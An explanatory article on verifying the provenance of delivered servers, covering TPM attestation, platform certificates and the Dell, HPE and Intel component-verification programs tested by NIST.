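# Hardware provenance, component attestation and trusted supplier programs

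## How could a buyer know that a delivered server is the one that was built?

Hardware provenance is the recorded history of a device and its parts from manufacture to the present owner. Most buyers of computers accept that history without verifying it. They check that the box holds the model they ordered, that it starts and that it runs at the advertised speed. All of those checks can miss a substituted chip or altered firmware (the low-level software that a device runs from its own chips before any operating system loads). Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that most organizations' security processes look only at a computer's visible state. Whether a buyer can verify more than that depends on who handled the machine, what the buyer wants to know and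 what kind of proof is available.

### From the chip factory to the data center

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of the kind that trains and runs large AI models, combines 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) with 36 general-purpose processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, hundreds of companies in more than 350 factories and 30 countries contribute to these racks, and 150 of those companies are in Taiwan.

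The chips are made first. A design company sends its layout to a chip factory, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant cuts the wafers up and mounts the chips. An AI processor's package also contains high-bandwidth memory, which is a separate product (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). The people who could alter the chip at this stage are the design company's engineers, the suppliers of any circuit blocks it licenses, and the staff of the factory, the packaging plant and the test line. Many chips also receive a secret key around this time, and much of the later proof depends on it.

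A board assembler then solders the processors, memory, power regulators and many small parts onto circuit boards and loads the first firmware. The assembler's staff, or any company that supplies it, could fit a different part or load different code. One of the small parts, the baseboard management controller (BMC), is a separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it can change startup settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots, all independently of the main operating system.

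Next, a system maker puts the boards into a chassis with drives, network cards and cooling, installs firmware of its choice and tests the result. The final user often has no direct relationship with this company. NVIDIA's direct customers include board makers, distributors and original design manufacturers (firms that build servers for other companies to sell or run). NVIDIA estimates in *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe. The company that runs a GPU may therefore have no contract with the company that designed it.

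Some machines pass through a reseller, which may store them for months and open them to add memory or drives. Diamond and colleagues describe a hypothetical but plausible case in which a company in a hurry buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before and has the reseller's technicians install them at night and on weekends. The company tests its hardware before deployment but notices a problem only once the servers are in use. One department finds that they are 25% slower than the old ones, and another sees them contacting foreign addresses where the company has no business. An investigation finds counterfeit parts in the servers and in the reseller's warehouse, along with malware that lets attackers move through the company's network.

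During shipping, carriers, warehouse workers and customs officers handle the server, and anyone able to intercept it could also gain access. At the data center, receiving staff, installers and repair contractors handle it too, and every replacement part arrives through its own supply chain. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers may also tamper with the data center's cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

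### What an altered AI server could cost

Few thieves would go to this trouble for an ordinary office server, but AI servers hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. IAPS estimates the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list of possible attacks on AI systems from the research organization RAND, which includes attacks involving the equipment an organization uses, along with bribery, break-ins and extortion.

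Wiping a suspect server and starting again is also unreliable, because malicious firmware can survive both a reinstalled operating system and a replaced disk, as Guo and Tomlinson note. They say demand for AI hardware has compressed development cycles and left a supply chain that is concentrated, high in volume and poorly secured. Their document, a NIST draft, supports the claim that AI servers are exposed to tampering, but it gives no count of tampered servers and so doesn't show how often tampering happens.

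### Genuine, unchanged and sound

"Is this server all right?" is really three questions, and people who sell security products do not always keep them apart.

- *Is the part genuine?* That is, did the company whose name is on it make it?
- *Is the machine unchanged since a given moment?* Answering this takes a record from that moment.
- *Was the machine sound at that moment?* It might already have had a flaw or a hidden function when somebody made the record.

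Whether a server's parts are genuine, whether it has changed since assembly, and whether its design is sound are separate questions. A genuine network card can arrive with altered firmware. A counterfeit card that was installed during assembly and left untouched will still match the parts list recorded that day. A server can also match its factory record in every detail and contain a weakness that someone put into the design. Diamond and colleagues take threats of all three kinds from NIST's main guide to supply chain risk, including counterfeit parts, the interception and modification of legitimate hardware, and the compromise of design or manufacture.

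A chip can be unsound even if it is genuine and nobody has altered it. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests and later produce wrong results without any error message.

When the record is made affects which changes a buyer can detect. A record made at the chip factory lets a buyer detect changes at any later stage. Diamond and colleagues also allow customers to make their own record as a baseline for checking machines in the field. A baseline made on delivery day can reveal later tampering, but any changes already made in the warehouse or the truck will appear normal.

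### How a machine gives evidence about itself

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity or state, which another party checks. It depends on a few cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short number of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so comparing two hashes is as good as comparing the files themselves.

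The owner of a private key uses it to compute a *digital signature* from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a *certificate chain*, a manufacturer's main key signs a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key signs one for the device. The buyer then needs to store only the manufacturer's main public key, instead of every device's key.

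Signatures establish who made a statement. To learn what code a machine runs, engineers use *measurements*: hashes of code or configuration that the machine records to report later. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard account of this process. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It gives the example of a machine that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), stores the result where the bootloader cannot alter it, and only then lets the bootloader run. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. Because each piece of code is measured before it runs, malicious code cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded.

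In many servers the record goes into a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and stores measurements while the machine starts. The TPM keeps them in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition follows the rule

new value = hash(old value, followed by the new measurement)

so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Bad code that runs late in the startup can add entries, but it cannot remove the earlier one that gives it away. Each TPM also has an *endorsement key*, unique to that chip, for which the TPM's maker issues a certificate. The TPM signs its reports with a further key that a buyer can trace back to the endorsement key. It is a passive recorder, though. Birkholz and colleagues stress that a TPM does not collect measurements itself and relies on some other component to supply them. If that component supplies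 false ones, the TPM will faithfully sign them.

The first code to run has no earlier code to measure it. This starting point is the *root of trust*, the small piece of hardware and unchangeable code whose correct behavior everything else in the device depends on. *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, states that a root of trust cannot create meaningful evidence about itself, so somebody outside the device has to describe it. The sequence of measurements, like the certificate chain, therefore depends on a manufacturer's word.

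RFC 9334 divides the work among several roles, which a delivered server would fill roughly like this:

| Role | Who fills it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server, or one component such as a GPU | *Evidence*: the claims and measurements that the device signs about itself |
| Endorser | Usually the maker of the chip or the TPM | *Endorsements*: signed statements about the device, such as a certificate for its key |
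| Reference value provider | Usually the maker of the firmware | *Reference values*: the measurements that good firmware should produce |
| Verifier | A program or service that the buyer trusts | A verdict, after comparing the evidence with the endorsements and reference values |
| Relying party | The buyer's system that puts servers to use | The decision to admit the server or refuse it |

Birkholz and colleagues give an example involving AI models, in which a model's owner keeps it encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation. If a machine passes when it should have failed, it receives the key and can decrypt the model's weights.

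The architecture allows one company to fill several roles. If a server maker certifies the keys, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, the buyer has to trust that one company for all three.

A machine that has been tampered with could replay a report from before the tampering. To prevent this, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a *nonce*, which the machine must include in what it signs. A correct reply proves that the signature is new, but the measurements it covers may be much older. A server that last started three months ago will report three-month-old measurements of its startup code.

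A valid endorsement also doesn't show that the machine is the right one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A server buyer has the same problem. A TPM certificate shows that a genuine TPM answered, but an intruder could have moved that TPM to another board or changed the parts around it. Platform certificates, which are signed lists of a machine's components tied to a root of trust inside it, are meant to narrow this gap.

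All of this depends on the factory having handled the keys properly. In some factories, equipment outside the device generates the private key and copies it in, so the key exists unencrypted in the factory for a time. Other devices generate their own key and release only the public half. That is safer, but an attacker on the production line could still submit their own public key and get the manufacturer to certify it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that in either case an attacker can forge evidence that the verifier could not tell from the real thing.

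### Three kinds of proof

Attestation produces only one of the kinds of proof that a buyer can collect. The term can be confusing because NIST defines it in two ways, as Smith (2024) points out in slides for the Trusted Computing Group. One definition is the process described above, which uses signed measurements from hardware. The other is someone's statement that a product has met certain requirements, which involves no machine.

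*Evidence from the machine* is hard to forge without the keys, and a buyer can check it repeatedly on every unit at little cost. It works well for detecting changes, at least to firmware, and for identifying parts that hold a key. But a cable, a power regulator or a bare circuit board has no key to sign with. The Trusted Computing Group's definition of attestation covers a device that is authentic, in a known configuration and running known software, but a known configuration or known software can still be unsound. An endorsement may add that a design conforms to some standard, but the buyer must then rely on whoever signed it.

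*Documents about the machine* include parts lists, test reports and certificates of conformity. They can cover components that have no keys and record events that leave no trace in the hardware, such as a change of owner. A signature protects a document's text but doesn't tie it to a particular machine, so somebody could swap the server and leave the genuine papers in the box. Documents are much more useful when the buyer can compare them with the machine, which a platform certificate is designed to allow.

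The last kind is *knowledge of the people and factories* that handled the machine. Diamond and colleagues mention a US database where government and industry share reports of suspected counterfeits, as well as buyers who examine a manufacturer's practices and spot-check deliveries. Their own project excludes these methods and covers only what a customer can verify electronically. That limit is sensible for a laboratory test, but it leaves out most of what a buyer could learn about soundness, because a flaw introduced during design or chip manufacture is already present when the first record is made. Inspections are also limited, since only a buyer with money and bargaining power can get into the factory, a visit shows only what happens on those days, and a spot check covers only the units the inspector opens.

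## What does a factory-signed platform certificate prove?

A platform certificate is a statement, signed by the server's maker, that a particular machine left the factory with a particular TPM and, if the maker chooses to list them, a particular set of parts. The buyer can then compare that list with the parts in the machine that arrived.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines version 1.1 of the format. The certificate mainly attests that the machine contains a unique TPM and a *trusted building block*, normally the code that takes the first measurement and the functions that initialize the TPM. The parts list is optional, and the 2020 text classes it among properties that are "not security related". By January 2026, when version 2.1 came out, the group was presenting the same list as a response to calls for a hardware bill of materials (a structured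 list of a product's parts and their makers). Buyers who use the certificate to look for swapped parts are therefore relying on a list that the 2020 standard treated as an inventory.

### What the certificate contains

| Field | Contents | Required in version 1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company that signed the certificate, normally the server's maker | Yes |
| Holder | A reference to the TPM's endorsement key certificate | Yes |
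| Platform maker, model and version | Text chosen by the maker | Yes |
| Platform serial number | The serial number visible to the customer | No |
| Security assertions | Claims about the root of trust, such as evaluations it has passed | No |
| Component list | One record for each listed part | No |
| Platform properties | Names and values of the issuer's choosing | No |
| Validity period and signature | Start and end dates, and the issuer's signature over the other fields | Yes |

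Under the profile, a company should not issue a certificate unless it is satisfied that the machine contains the TPM named in the certificate. The buyer relies on the issuer to have made that check.

The *holder* field identifies a single TPM by the name of the authority that certified its endorsement key and the serial number of that key's certificate, rather than by the key itself. Diamond and colleagues print part of a certificate from an HP pilot laptop. The issuer is a test authority at HP, while the holder field names a certificate authority at Infineon, which made the TPM. Even this simple case involves two companies, each vouching for its own product.

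A platform certificate must include the platform serial number if a company wants to enroll its machines remotely. The company knows the serial numbers of the machines it bought, and each machine's certificate links its serial number to a TPM. The security assertions need careful reading because they can list an evaluation as completed, in progress, or only something the product was designed to meet.

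Each record in the component list must give the part's class, manufacturer and model. The serial number, revision, network address and whether the part is field-replaceable are optional. The class is a four-byte code. In the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023), the first two bytes give a category and the last two a subcategory, so an Ethernet adapter is 0x00090002, a GPU is 0x00010006 and a baseboard management controller is 0x00050012. Issuers may give only the category, listing a CPU simply as a processor. The registry also includes a deprecated code that classified the baseboard management controller as memory, and programs that read older certificates must recognize both codes.

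The maker and model fields are free text, and the format does not ensure that the text is useful. For example, the HP sample lists the laptop's chassis with the maker "HP" and the model "10".

A component record can also point to a separate platform certificate for that component. The maker of a GPU board could certify the board and everything on it, and the system maker's certificate could refer to the board certificate by a hash of the board certificate's signature. A verifier would repeat the whole check for each certificate. When several companies build a rack in stages, this would let each company vouch only for what it assembled.

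The *platform properties* hold any other facts the issuer thinks will interest customers. The certificate may also give an address where the maker publishes the measurements that good firmware should produce.

### Why the certificate can do without a key

A version 1.1 platform certificate is an *attribute certificate*. It attaches facts to a holder that another certificate already identifies, and it does not certify a key. Similarly, a visa refers to a passport's number and relies on the passport to identify the traveler.

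According to the Trusted Computing Group, separate certificates make sense when the facts about a platform and the TPM's endorsement key have different life cycles. The key normally lasts as long as the TPM, but a parts list goes out of date as soon as somebody replaces a memory module. If one certificate held both, each replacement would mean certifying the key again. Separate certificates also let each company certify only what it knows, since the TPM's maker doesn't know which network card will end up in the server.

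The certificate has no key of its own and anyone can copy the file onto another machine, so having a copy proves nothing. The Dell and HP laptops in Diamond and colleagues' project stored their certificates on an ordinary disk partition. This was reasonable because changing the file breaks the signature, and a file from another machine names the wrong TPM. An intruder could still delete the file, and the buyer would then need another copy from the maker.

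Version 1.0 also had a form of the certificate that contained a public key. Version 1.1 dropped this form as redundant, and the 2.x versions brought it back. This form lets a verifier directly challenge the machine to prove that it holds the matching private key.

### From fixed records to traits

The Trusted Computing Group released version 1.0 of its platform certificate specification in January 2018 and version 1.1 in April 2020. Version 1.1 added class codes, references to components' own certificates, and delta certificates that record later changes. Its component record still had a fixed set of fields, so recording a new kind of fact meant revising the format.

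Version 2.0, from July 2024, replaced the form with a list of *traits*, and version 2.1 keeps that structure. NSA Cybersecurity's *All Classes and Interfaces* documents this structure in the manual for paccor, a US National Security Agency program that creates platform certificates. Each trait has an identifier for the type of data, a category for the fact it records, a registry whose conventions apply, and the value itself. A trait can hold a network address or a country of origin. It can also hold a component's public key or whole certificate, which are much more important for provenance.

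The issuer names a registry because the same part can have different names depending on where a program looks. There are now four component class registries: the Trusted Computing Group's general one, one for storage devices, one for PCIe (the connection that GPUs and network cards use) and one based on SMBIOS (System Management BIOS, a standard table in which a computer's firmware describes the machine to software). The choice of registry shows how the issuer collected the information, so that the verifier can collect it in the same way.

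NSA Cybersecurity's *Tutorial* includes an example parts list for an ASUS laptop that gives the firmware maker's name in words, as "American Megatrends International, LLC.", but identifies the storage drive partly by the codes 1C5C:1C5C:ACE42E. A verifier set up to look for the drive maker's name in words would report a mismatch even if nobody had altered the laptop.

The 2.x versions also accept roots of trust other than a TPM, including DICE, a method of deriving a component's keys from a chip secret and a measurement of the first code it runs. This flexibility makes it harder to use old and new tools together. NSA Cybersecurity's *Which Spec Version?* advises issuers to choose a version that the recipient's software can check, and warns that some 2.x records lose information when converted to an older format.

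### Checking a delivered server

A full check has five steps.

1. *Check the signature.* The verifier uses the issuer's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the certificate since the issuer signed it.

2. *Follow the chain to the maker's root.* The issuer's key needs a certificate that leads back to the server maker's main key. The buyer should get that main key separately from the server, because an intruder who could replace both the key and the certificate could sign any list at all. The verifier should also check the validity dates and whether the maker has revoked the certificate. Platform certificates are meant to stay valid for the machine's normal life, so an old server should not fail on its dates alone.

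3. *Prove that the named TPM is present.* The verifier reads the endorsement key certificate from the TPM, follows its separate chain to the TPM's maker and compares it with the holder field. This comparison is not enough, since the certificate is public and anyone could have copied it. The verifier therefore encrypts a random secret so that only the private endorsement key can recover it. It also ties the secret to the key with which the TPM will sign its reports. If the correct secret comes back, the verifier knows that the named TPM holds both keys.

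4. *Take an inventory.* A program reads the identifiers of the parts now in the machine, from the SMBIOS table and from the devices themselves. Diamond and colleagues started some of their machines over the network for this step, using an operating system that the buyer supplied. A compromised system on the server's own disk then had no chance to falsify the results.

5. *Compare the inventory with the certificate.* The program looks for parts that are missing, added or different.

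The third step is easy to leave incomplete. Diamond and colleagues report that Intel's tool checks the TPM by comparing endorsement key serial numbers. A matching number does not by itself show that the TPM holds the private key.

### A network card swapped after the factory

Suppose a server leaves the factory with an Ethernet card, which the server's platform certificate lists under class 0x00090002 with the manufacturer "Example Networks" and the model "EN-200". In a warehouse, an intruder replaces the card with another but leaves the TPM and the certificate alone.

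At the data center, the first three steps succeed. The maker really did sign this certificate, and the TPM named in it really is in the machine. Only the inventory can expose the swap. Whether it does depends on what the new card reports and on how much the factory wrote down:

| Card now in the server | Factory recorded class, maker and model | Factory also recorded the serial number |
|---|---|---|
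| A different model | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The same model, reporting its own serial number | Match | Mismatch |
| The same model, reporting the original card's serial number | Match | Match |
| The original card with altered firmware | Match | Match |

The second row is the strongest argument for recording serial numbers. Because the serial number is optional in version 1.1, a certificate can meet every requirement and still not reveal that one EN-200 was swapped for another. A buyer who wants this protection has to ask for serial numbers in the purchase contract and then check that the certificates include them.

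Recording the card's network address as well would provide the same kind of check as the serial number, with the same weakness. The card reports both values itself, so an intruder who can program a card with a copied serial number may be able to copy the address too.

### Which parts of the proof are cryptographic?

Nobody can change the factory's signed list without breaking the signature, and nobody can pass the TPM challenge without the private key. The inventory that is compared with the list usually has no such protection.

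A serial number appears on labels and in management software, and anyone who reads it can program it into another device. A device can show that it holds a private key without revealing the key, so a protected private key gives it a cryptographic identity, which a serial number alone does not provide.

SMBIOS strings are a weaker form of identification. The firmware writes them into a table while the machine starts, and the inventory program reads the table afterward. Whoever controls the firmware can put the expected text in the table regardless of which parts are present. Starting the server from a trusted operating system does not solve this, because that system still reads the same table.

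A verifier that checks the firmware's measurements would detect altered firmware, but even unaltered firmware can only pass on what the parts report. If a replacement card has the original's serial number in its memory, the server's firmware will copy that number into the inventory.

The factory's list has a similar weakness because it also depends on an inventory. When Dell produced certificates for Diamond and colleagues' laptops, its factory software collected component data from each machine and put it into the certificate. If a counterfeit card reported a plausible maker and serial number during such a scan, the certificate would list it like any other component, and the signature would protect a false record.

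Certificate traits let a verifier detect copied serial numbers on parts that can hold a key. If the certificate contains the network card's public key, the verifier can challenge the card as well as the TPM, and a card with only a copied serial number will fail the challenge. The verifier can't check small parts without keys this way.

The weaker identifiers still add to the TPM's proof. If the certificate lists components in detail, an intruder who moves a genuine TPM to another board must also make that board report the old board's serial number, and do the same for every other listed part that has changed. This takes more work and leaves more chances for a mistake.

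### Changes by resellers and owners

The inventory program cannot distinguish a legitimate upgrade from a malicious swap. If a reseller adds memory before delivery, the server will no longer match its factory certificate. *Delta platform certificates* record such changes without replacing the original certificate.

A delta certificate's holder field refers to the earlier certificate, while a factory certificate's refers to the TPM. The delta certificate repeats the platform's maker, model, version and any serial number, and lists only the differences, marking each as added, modified or removed. If the reseller had replaced the EN-200 openly, its delta certificate would mark the old card as removed and the new one as added.

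Several companies can add delta certificates in turn. The verifier checks every signature, starts from the factory's list and applies the changes in order to work out what the server should now contain. The Trusted Computing Group expects system integrators and resellers to issue these certificates, while Diamond and colleagues say they generally come from the organization that owns the machine. Both can issue them, so an owner who replaces a failed drive can sign a delta certificate and keep checking the server against an up-to-date list.

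A delta certificate cannot cover every change, because its issuer must not alter or replace the TPM, or invalidate the maker's claims about the trusted building block. Even a command that makes the TPM generate new endorsement keys would break the link to the factory certificate. Replacing the TPM is a reason for the maker to revoke the original certificate, so a repair that installs a new main board with a new TPM needs a new platform certificate.

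Each delta certificate also adds a company that the buyer must trust, because the factory's signature does not cover the reseller's changes. The buyer has to decide whose signatures to accept and for which changes. If the hypothetical reseller did not know its warehouse held counterfeit parts, it could have signed a delta certificate in good faith for the servers it modified, and every counterfeit part would have matched the certificate. A dishonest employee with access to the signing key could do the same on purpose. Buyers can limit this risk by accepting a reseller's signature only for certain changes, such as added memory or drives, and asking questions about a new network card or management controller.

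### What follows from a pass or a failure

If all five steps succeed, the buyer knows that the server's maker signed this list, that the machine has access to the TPM named in it, and that the machine reports the listed parts. This is good evidence against shipping mix-ups, unrecorded upgrades and careless substitution. It is weaker evidence against a skilled intruder, who could have copied the identifiers, altered firmware inside a listed part or added something that does not report itself.

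What a pass proves also depends on which components the certificate lists. A certificate without a component list will pass whenever the right TPM is present, whatever else has changed. Before relying on a pass, a buyer should find out which parts the maker lists and which of them have serial numbers or keys.

The meaning of a failure depends on which step fails. A broken chain may only mean that the verifier lacks one of the manufacturer's intermediate certificates. Diamond and colleagues advise buyers to get the correct chain from the manufacturer so that good machines do not fail for this reason. If the chain is complete but the signature is still wrong, the file is damaged or somebody has changed it.

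A failed TPM check is harder to explain away. The certificate may belong to another machine, or somebody may have replaced the TPM or the board that carries it. Checking the platform serial number can help to show whether the certificate belongs to another machine. In either case, the buyer can no longer link the factory's list to the delivered server, and only the maker can restore that link.

An inventory mismatch points to a particular part. Tampering can cause a mismatch, but so can a warranty repair, a reseller's upgrade or a verifier that uses the wrong registry. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping new machines on a quarantine network until they pass verification. If the repair and sales records don't explain the mismatch, someone should open the server and look at the part.

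## How do server makers' verification programs work, and how have they been tested?

Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel each run a program that lets a buyer compare a delivered server with a signed record from the factory. All three use platform certificates, but they differ in who signs the record, where the buyer finds it and how a repaired machine gets a new record. Diamond and colleagues used all three programs in NIST's laboratory, and most of the details in this table come from their account.

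| | Dell Secured Component Verification (SCV) | HPE Platform Certificate Verification Tool (PCVT) | Intel Transparent Supply Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Dell | HPE | Intel, from data that the machine's manufacturer uploads |
| Location of the certificate | The server's management controller | Secure storage in the server | Intel's web portal |
| Parts compared | Main board, processor, memory, drives, power supplies, network cards, TPM, management controller | The hardware list that HPE's factory recorded | Main board, chassis, processor, memory, drives, power supplies, network devices |
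| Who runs the check | The buyer, offline | The buyer, offline | The buyer, after downloading the files |
| After a repair | Dell's technicians take a new inventory and Dell signs it | No procedure described | The buyer uploads a new inventory and Intel signs it |

### Dell's certificate and the management controller

Dell's baseboard management controller is the Integrated Dell Remote Access Controller, or iDRAC. After the factory assembles a server, a program on it collects an inventory of its parts' identifiers. iDRAC creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The server sends the inventory and the public key to Dell's certificate authority, which signs them as a single certificate. The factory stores this certificate in iDRAC. According to NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a security review that Dell commissioned, the factory then runs the full verification process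 once before shipping.

The buyer boots the delivered server over the network into the buyer's own operating system and runs Dell's tool. The tool verifies the signature and the certificate chain, then challenges iDRAC to prove that it holds the private key. If any of these checks fails, the tool stops before checking the parts. Otherwise it takes a new inventory, marks each part as a match or a mismatch, and logs the expected and detected parts.

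The tool has to test iDRAC first because iDRAC also supplies much of the inventory. Memory modules do not answer challenges themselves, so the tool relies on iDRAC to report them correctly. A flaw in iDRAC could therefore undermine both the identity check and the parts list.

Some failures have harmless causes. Dell (2020) warns that the check fails if certain USB ports are off, and that the results will be wrong if somebody removes a drive and iDRAC has not yet registered the change. A match can also be misleading. Dell explains in its guide to versions 1.5 to 1.8 that with an older certificate, one TPM entry reads "Match" even though the expected value is "Unknown", because the certificate does not contain that information. Buyers therefore have reason to read the detailed log as well as the overall result.

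### An outside review of Dell's design

NCC Group, a security company, reviewed two generations of Dell servers in February 2021. *Public Report* (Fernick, 2021) introduces a summary that Dell agreed to release. Dell received the full report.

NCC Group's consultants had Dell's documentation and source code, and network access to a running server. They considered an attacker who gets hold of a server during shipping. They did not examine the factory's systems, parts compromised before they reached the factory, or shipping safeguards such as sealed containers.

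They concluded that the parts of the server that SCV relies on would be difficult to compromise. iDRAC's read-only startup code verifies the first program it loads, and each program verifies the next, so an intruder who rewrites iDRAC's flash memory cannot simply install different code. iDRAC also rejects older firmware versions, which might have known flaws even though Dell signed them.

The main limit NCC Group found was that only iDRAC and the TPM could prove their identity remotely, because most makers of other components had not yet provided a way to do so. NCC Group also recommended better protection against devices that read or write the server's memory directly. It advised buyers to reset iDRAC to factory settings before running SCV, and to wipe the boot drive and reinstall the operating system.

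This is useful evidence about the design, though Dell paid for it and NCC Group does not claim complete coverage. The published summary reports no trial in which someone fitted an implant to a server to see whether SCV would detect it.

### HPE's factory identities

HPE's server in the NIST project had a platform certificate and two keys, each with its own certificate from HPE. The *initial device identity* key permanently identifies the server, for example when it joins a company's network. The private identity key is stored in the TPM and cannot be exported. The *initial attestation key* signs the TPM's reports.

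PCVT checks that all three certificates lead back to HPE's main certificate and then compares the server's hardware with the platform certificate. HPE publishes the tool as a bootable disc image and as open-source software, so a buyer can read the code and build the program independently, as the NIST laboratory did.

HPE stored its main certificate in the server next to the platform certificate, so an isolated site can run the check without a network connection. The buyer still needs a separate copy of the main certificate from HPE to compare with the stored one.

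The signer in the NIST project was also an HPE demonstration authority. The project showed that the certificates and the tool work together, but gave little evidence about how HPE protects the keys it uses for ordinary customers.

### Intel as signer for other companies' machines

Intel's program covers machines that other companies assemble. The manufacturer runs Intel software in its factory to produce the data for a platform certificate and a separate *Direct Platform Data* file. The file includes part, batch and lot numbers, and information about where components came from. A buyer could use it to find every machine with memory from a suspect batch, which a list of makers and models would not allow.

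The manufacturer uploads both files to Intel, which signs them. The buyer enters the machine's serial number on Intel's portal, downloads the files and runs a tool that compares them with a new scan. Because the files don't travel with the machine, a thief in the warehouse cannot delete them. But Intel signs the results of a scan done in another company's factory, so the buyer has to trust that factory's staff as well as Intel.

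### Who signs again after a repair?

Replacing a memory module causes a mismatch in any of these programs until somebody updates the record. Diamond and colleagues report that Dell's field technicians use special tools to take a new inventory, which Dell's certificate authority then signs. But Dell's guides, both from 2020 and for versions 1.5 to 1.8, say that SCV supports only servers shipped directly to the customer and does not cover replaced parts or changes by resellers.

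The two accounts may describe different services, since Dell could give its technicians tools that the standard product doesn't include. A buyer who expects to repair servers should ask Dell for the procedure in writing before relying on SCV for a server's whole life.

With Intel's program, the buyer's administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel issues new files. The NIST laboratory did this successfully with laptops. The process is quick, but the new files Intel signs record what the administrator's scan found, not what a factory installed. An administrator who had secretly swapped a network card could upload the altered configuration and get a valid certificate for it. Buyers can reduce this risk by having a second person approve each upload and by keeping the original files.

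Diamond and colleagues describe no equivalent procedure for HPE's servers. For some of the project's laptops, they recorded changes in delta certificates.

### Do the programs cover GPU servers?

Dell still maintains SCV. Its manuals page, *Secured Component Verification (SCV)*, lists release notes for version 2.9.0 and a user's guide, both updated on September 29, 2026. Dell (2023) described SCV as part of its entire PowerEdge server line, although the guides require a license for it. Dell also offers fixes for multiple security vulnerabilities in SCV itself.

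It is harder to establish whether SCV covers the parts that matter most in an AI server. The 2020 version listed no add-in cards, and it did not support InfiniBand, a type of network that many AI clusters use to connect their servers. For later versions, Dell added "PCIe add-on cards" to the list. It also published the guide for the PowerEdge R760XA, a server designed to hold GPUs. A GPU on an ordinary add-in card should count as a PCIe add-on card, but Dell's list does not name GPUs. Many larger AI servers carry their GPUs on a separate board, and it is unclear from the category's name whether SCV would list them.

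Intel offers its program on "select" Core and Xeon platforms, according to Intel's *Transparent Supply Chain*, and the data file includes add-in cards. The program therefore excludes racks such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which use NVIDIA's own general-purpose processors. Diamond and colleagues only refer readers to HPE's website for the current list of supported HPE servers.

The safest course for a buyer of GPU servers is to request a sample certificate for the exact model and check whether it lists the GPUs. Even if it does, a match may show only that each GPU reports the expected identifiers. It does not show that the GPU holds a particular key or runs unaltered firmware.

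### What NIST's demonstration tested

NIST's project, published in December 2022 as Special Publication 1800-34, is the most detailed public trial of these programs. It used Dell Latitude and HP EliteBook laptops and a Lenovo ThinkPad. Its three servers, none of which was a GPU server, were a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a machine built on an Intel server board, to which the team attached three Seagate drives.

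The team worked through three scenarios:

- *Creating the record.* The team first made its own certificates for the Dell and HP laptops. Later the two companies supplied laptops with certificates from their factories.
- *Acceptance testing.* An administrator receives a machine through a channel that nobody can verify, checks it against its certificate and adds it to the company's inventory.
- *Monitoring in use.* Software repeats the check on machines already in service and alerts staff if something has changed.

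For the Dell and HP laptops, the team used HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up), software from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One part of HIRS runs on the machine being checked, reads the TPM's certificate and takes an inventory. The other runs on a separate server and compares the results with the platform certificate. If the machine passes, the server issues a certificate for the key the TPM will use to sign its reports.

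Using servers from different makers also created extra work for the project team. Dell's tool ran in a Windows environment and HPE's in a Linux one, and each program produced its parts list in a different format. The team had to write software to convert the lists before one inventory system could hold them all.

The team also ran a few tests of whether the tools reject bad machines. The check in Intel's tool correctly failed when they gave it the data file for a different machine, and again when they supplied the wrong platform certificate. To test HIRS, they enrolled a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), changed its virtual hardware to imitate a component swap, and confirmed that the monitoring system detected the change. HP's laptops responded correctly to simulated attacks on their firmware settings and to the removal of a cover, which disabled the laptop until an administrator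 unlocked it.

These results show that the comparison step works when the tool receives accurate information. None of the mismatch tests involved replacing a real part in a real server. The virtual machine reported its new hardware accurately, so the tests don't measure how often the tools would catch a part with copied identifiers.

Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was not a comprehensive test or a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers, and that it could not identify all weaknesses. They also warn that organizations trying the design should expect "gaps and challenges", since some of the software was only a proof of concept.

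That software included HIRS, which the NSA described in 2022 as a prototype for testing and development that was unsuitable for production use. Dell has since directed some PC buyers to it. Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates* explains how to set up HIRS to check a certificate stored on the computer, but Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* rules out technical support for third-party validation tools. Buyers who use HIRS therefore need staff who can run and troubleshoot it without Dell's help.

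### The NSA's advice to buyers

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends an automated acceptance test for every computer on delivery. The test should confirm that:

- Secure Boot, which blocks startup software without an approved signature, is on.
- The TPM is on and active.
- The machine has a valid platform certificate, and its parts match the certificate.

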